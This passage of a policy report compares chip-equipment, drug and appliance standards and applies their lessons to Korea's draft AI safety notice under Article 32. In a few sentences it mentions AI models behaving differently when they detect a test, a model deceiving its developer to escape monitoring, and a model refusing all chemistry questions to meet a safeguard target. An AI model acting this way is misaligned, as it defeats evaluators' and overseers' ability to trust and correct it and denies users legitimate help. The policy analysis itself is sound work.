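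The supplier may not have been at fault, but the incident showed why a chipmaker would want strict rules for suppliers. An equipment maker saves a little money by skipping a security check, but the chipmaker bears most of the loss if an infected machine stops production. TSMC also buys enough equipment that suppliers have to take its requirements seriously.

TSMC began work on a standard in 2018 or 2019 with SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's international association. Leon Chang of TSMC and Ares Cho of the public laboratory ITRI led the task force, according to SEMI, which published E187 in January 2022. The standard has twelve requirements covering operating systems, network security, protection of individual computers, and security monitoring. ISAGCA's *Understanding the Relationship Between SEMI E187 and ISA/IEC 62443* gives several examples of what a supplier must do:

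- ship no machine with an operating system that its maker no longer supports;
- document how to install security updates;
- scan each machine for known weaknesses before shipment and report the results;
- scan it for malware and record the scanner's name and version, what it covered and the date.

A buyer can check these duties from a few documents, without deciding what was "appropriate". The broader international standard, IEC 62443, leaves suppliers more choice over how to test their products. E187 is more precise, but it applies only to Windows or Linux computers on the equipment, not to industrial controllers or the factory's own production software, so the drafting that TSMC led put duties on its suppliers and none on TSMC.

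TSMC made compliance with SEMI E187 a condition of its purchasing contracts in 2023, according to its report *A Responsible Purchaser*. That year two Taiwanese suppliers, Gallant Precision Machining and Contrel Technology, became the first to pass outside verification. Cho's *Expanding on Taiwan's SEMI E187 Development* reports that E187 was SEMI's second-best-selling standard in both 2022 and 2023.

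Sales of the document do not show how many machines comply with it. In 2022 its promoters hoped for full adoption in Taiwan's chip industry within four years, according to SEMI's *Highlights from Cybersecurity Standards Webinar*. But the digital ministry, SEMI and TSMC did not launch a certification programme until December 2025, and TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Sets New Cybersecurity Standards for Chip Suppliers* reported the first certified testing laboratory in August 2026.

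The state holds little information under the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Specification for Fab Equipment Certification Scheme* (2026). The ministry and SEMI own the scheme jointly and can revise its rules, but they cannot influence individual certification decisions. Independent certification bodies make those decisions using reports from accredited laboratories. The ministry sees test results only in aggregated or non-confidential form unless the applicant agrees to share more.

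Certificates last three years, and the certification body must check the equipment at least once in that time. The body can suspend or revoke a certificate, but the scheme includes no fines. A supplier that fails may also lose its sales to TSMC, which is a stronger penalty.

Buyers and sellers both take part in the committee responsible for E187. SEMI's *Information & Control Taiwan TC Chapter Meeting Summary and Minutes* (2025) lists TSMC and the chip-packaging company ASE alongside the Japanese equipment makers SCREEN, Hitachi High-Tech and Kokusai Electric. ITRI attended, but no ministry did. A TSMC employee chaired the meeting and another leads the task force. Suppliers can therefore object to a clause, but they would find it hard to outweigh their largest customer.

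Cho acknowledges that the standard is too generic for equipment of very different complexity and that its checklist defines risks inconsistently. To address these problems, SEMI's *Revision to E187-0122 Specification for Cybersecurity of Fab Equipment* (2024) proposes covering more operating systems and internal components, adding rules for Wi-Fi and 5G, and introducing three security levels. The task force planned to finish a draft by the end of 2024 and get it approved a year later, but in June 2025 it was still reviewing the text line by line. No revised edition is known to have been published since.

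### The ICH guidelines: joint drafts, regulators' decisions

In 1990 the drug regulators and pharmaceutical industry associations of Japan, Europe and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Companies had been repeating tests on animals and patients to satisfy three sets of rules. The regulators already knew drug testing well, because companies had to submit test results before they could sell a medicine. Regulators therefore had files from many competing firms, and they could also inspect research sites.

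A new guideline begins with a concept paper. Any ICH party or observer may propose one, according to VNRAS's *Introduction to ICH Website* (2017). The text then goes through five steps, whose opening stages LIMSWiki's *International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use* describes:

1. Experts from regulators and industry agree on a technical document and sign it.
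2. ICH's assembly, which includes the industry associations, confirms the consensus. The regulators then adopt the text as a draft guideline.
3. Each regulator consults the public in its own region, and the working group revises the draft.
4. The regulators alone adopt the final guideline.
5. Each regulator puts it into effect under its own law.

The assembly's regulatory members alone decided to move a guideline on using everyday medical data to study drug safety through the fourth step in September 2025, European Pharmaceutical Review reported. Regulators also hold the leading offices. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* lists officials from Switzerland, Canada, Japan and the United States as chairs and vice-chairs of the assembly and management committee.

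ICH had published nearly 70 guidelines by its thirtieth anniversary (ICH, 2021). One created a common format for applications, so a company can prepare much the same file for several countries. RQA's *ICH Assembly Meeting, Singapore* (2025) reports 25 members and 41 observers. The newest members are the regulators of Nigeria and South Africa. The guidelines have therefore spread well beyond the countries whose companies helped write them.

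ICH has a procedure for revising its guidelines but no fixed schedule. Its guideline on good clinical practice, which covers how companies run trials on people, dates from 1996. The regulators adopted a first revision in 2016 and a second in 2025.

Critics say the guidelines favoured large companies. The founding industry associations represented firms that develop new drugs, and the international association of generic manufacturers became a member only in 2016. In *Progress, Innovation and Regulatory Science in Drug Development* (2002), the sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed argued that ICH had loosened some safety tests to speed up development. For example, American regulators had expected year-long toxicity studies in dogs and other non-rodents, but ICH chose nine months. ICH's defenders could reply that shorter tests spare animals and bring useful drugs to patients sooner.

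The World Health Organization raised the opposite worry about manufacturing standards in a 2002 report, warning that poorer countries could lose essential medicines if they held local producers to costly ICH rules with little proven benefit for patients. Both criticisms could be right. A company developing new drugs gains from shorter tests and can afford manufacturing standards that a small generic producer cannot.

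Giving regulators the final decision offers limited protection against this kind of bias. They can reject or change a clause, but only after industry experts have helped decide which issues the guideline covers and which options to consider.

### How they compare with the failures

The table sets these three standards beside the tsunami method used at Fukushima, the WIPI phone standard and Korea's accredited certificates.

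| | Outside measurement | Firms with opposed interests | Fixed revision date | Regulator's final say | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Runner | Yes; competitors can repeat the tests | Yes; makers of better and worse products | Yes; tied to the target year | Yes | Publicity and small fines |
| SEMI E187 | Partly; accredited laboratories only since 2026 | Yes; buyers and suppliers | No, but certificates expire | No; SEMI controls the standard | Loss of certificate and sales |
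| ICH | Yes; trial data and inspections | Few at first; generic makers joined later | No | Yes | Refusal to approve a drug |
| Tsunami method | Available, but the regulator did not insist on it | No; power companies shared an interest | No | Yes, but it deferred to the industry | Weak for existing reactors |
| WIPI | No | Few; foreign phone makers had little say | No | Yes | Ban on phones without it |
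| Accredited certificates | Little | Few; foreign browser makers had little say | No | Yes | No legal effect for other signatures |

The regulator's final say and penalties do not distinguish the standards that lasted from those that failed. Korean officials had full authority over WIPI and could keep phones without it off the market, which made the rule more harmful. Top Runner, which lasted, has much milder penalties. Final authority still matters when a rule goes wrong, because it let Korea's regulator abolish WIPI once the harm became obvious.

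Outside measurement and opposed interests distinguish the two groups better. They also reinforce each other. In the Mitsubishi case, Nissan had both the means to test the cars and a reason to report what it found. Only Top Runner has a fixed revision date, so a standard can evidently last without one. But E187's revision has been slow, and ICH took twenty years to first revise its clinical practice guideline, which suggests that revisions tend to be slow without a deadline.

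Six cases are too few to show which of the five features help a standard last. Five features, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and six standards can cover at most six of them. The six are also well known because of how they turned out, so there may be forgotten standards that had outside measurement and opposed interests but failed anyway. Japan's home-appliance makers were highly competitive in 1998, which could explain much of Top Runner's success.

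The harms from AI are also harder to measure than a refrigerator's electricity use, which a laboratory can test in a few days, or a drug's side effects, which a trial can count. No trial can count AI-assisted pandemics, and an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. AI safety tests mostly measure abilities and safeguards, which are only indirect evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

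### Applying the same features to Korea's draft

Korea's draft notice on Article 32 is weakest on measurement by outsiders. A covered developer assesses its own risks and sends the results to MSIT. Korea's AI safety institute cannot require a developer to hand over a model, and the draft includes nothing like the independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

MSIT could borrow Top Runner's method for safeguards. Suppose the institute tests every major model available in Korea with secret questions and finds that the best one refuses 97 percent of requests for help with weapons while still answering 95 percent of ordinary chemistry questions. MSIT could make both figures the target for all covered models a year later. It would need both figures because a model could reach the first by refusing to discuss chemistry at all. Foreign developers could not easily call the target impossible,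 since one of them or a Korean competitor would already have met it.

The averaging rule should not carry over to AI, where a minimum should apply to every model. A developer with nine models that refuse 99 percent of dangerous requests and one that refuses 50 percent averages 94.1 percent, but anyone who wants help with a weapon will use the tenth model. Siderius and Nakagami recommend a true minimum even for appliances, because it is easier to enforce. A target year three to ten years ahead would also be far too distant for AI models, which developers replace within months.

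MSIT could make a simpler improvement by requiring each submission to list the tests a developer ran, with their versions, dates and scores, much as E187 does for malware scans. Officials would then see immediately if a developer had skipped a test or used an old version. The list would not show whether the tests were good, so the institute would still have to repeat some of them.

In *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), BSA asks MSIT to define incidents by specific harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage. This would help with measuring incidents because hospitals, police and insurers record such harms, so MSIT could check companies' reports against outside evidence. But the list would miss warning signs that come before any injury. California's definition includes a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if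 this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Korea could add a similar category.

BSA also wants the duty to report to begin only when a company has confirmed an incident. This would reduce false alarms, but would let a company delay its report by delaying its investigation. MSIT could accept a preliminary report on reasonable suspicion and let the company withdraw it later.

In Korea, foreign laboratories, Korean developers and start-ups have opposed interests and disagree about who should carry the duties. Large customers are a less obvious source of pressure. A bank or hospital that would be harmed by a faulty AI system has much the same reason as TSMC to be strict with its supplier. That reason is weaker for catastrophes whose victims are mostly people other than the customer. The government would have to represent those people, which it could do by attaching safety conditions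 to its own AI purchases and to the chips it gives developers.

The draft provisions that BSA describes include no revision date. BSA wants MSIT to wait for the study group, because companies might otherwise prepare for duties that soon change. That concern is valid, but waiting for a perfect text could leave the most powerful systems without binding rules for a long time. MSIT could adopt the notice now and set it to expire in a year or two, so that it would have to review the computing threshold and definitions before renewing them. Taiwan's certification scheme announces revisions at least six months before they take effect, and a similar period would reduce wasted preparation.

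MSIT already has the final say over the notice. It could follow ICH's sequence by having the study group prepare a technical draft by a set date, then publishing the draft for comment and deciding alone. Companies would still influence the choice of questions, so the safety institute should be able to add its own questions at the start.

Penalties look less urgent in light of Top Runner. The AI Basic Act's maximum fine is small, but it is roughly three times the million yen that Japan can impose on an appliance maker. Japan could rely on publicity because it had comparable figures to publish, which MSIT lacks. MSIT could resume its investigations first and delay fines until companies have had more time to prepare.
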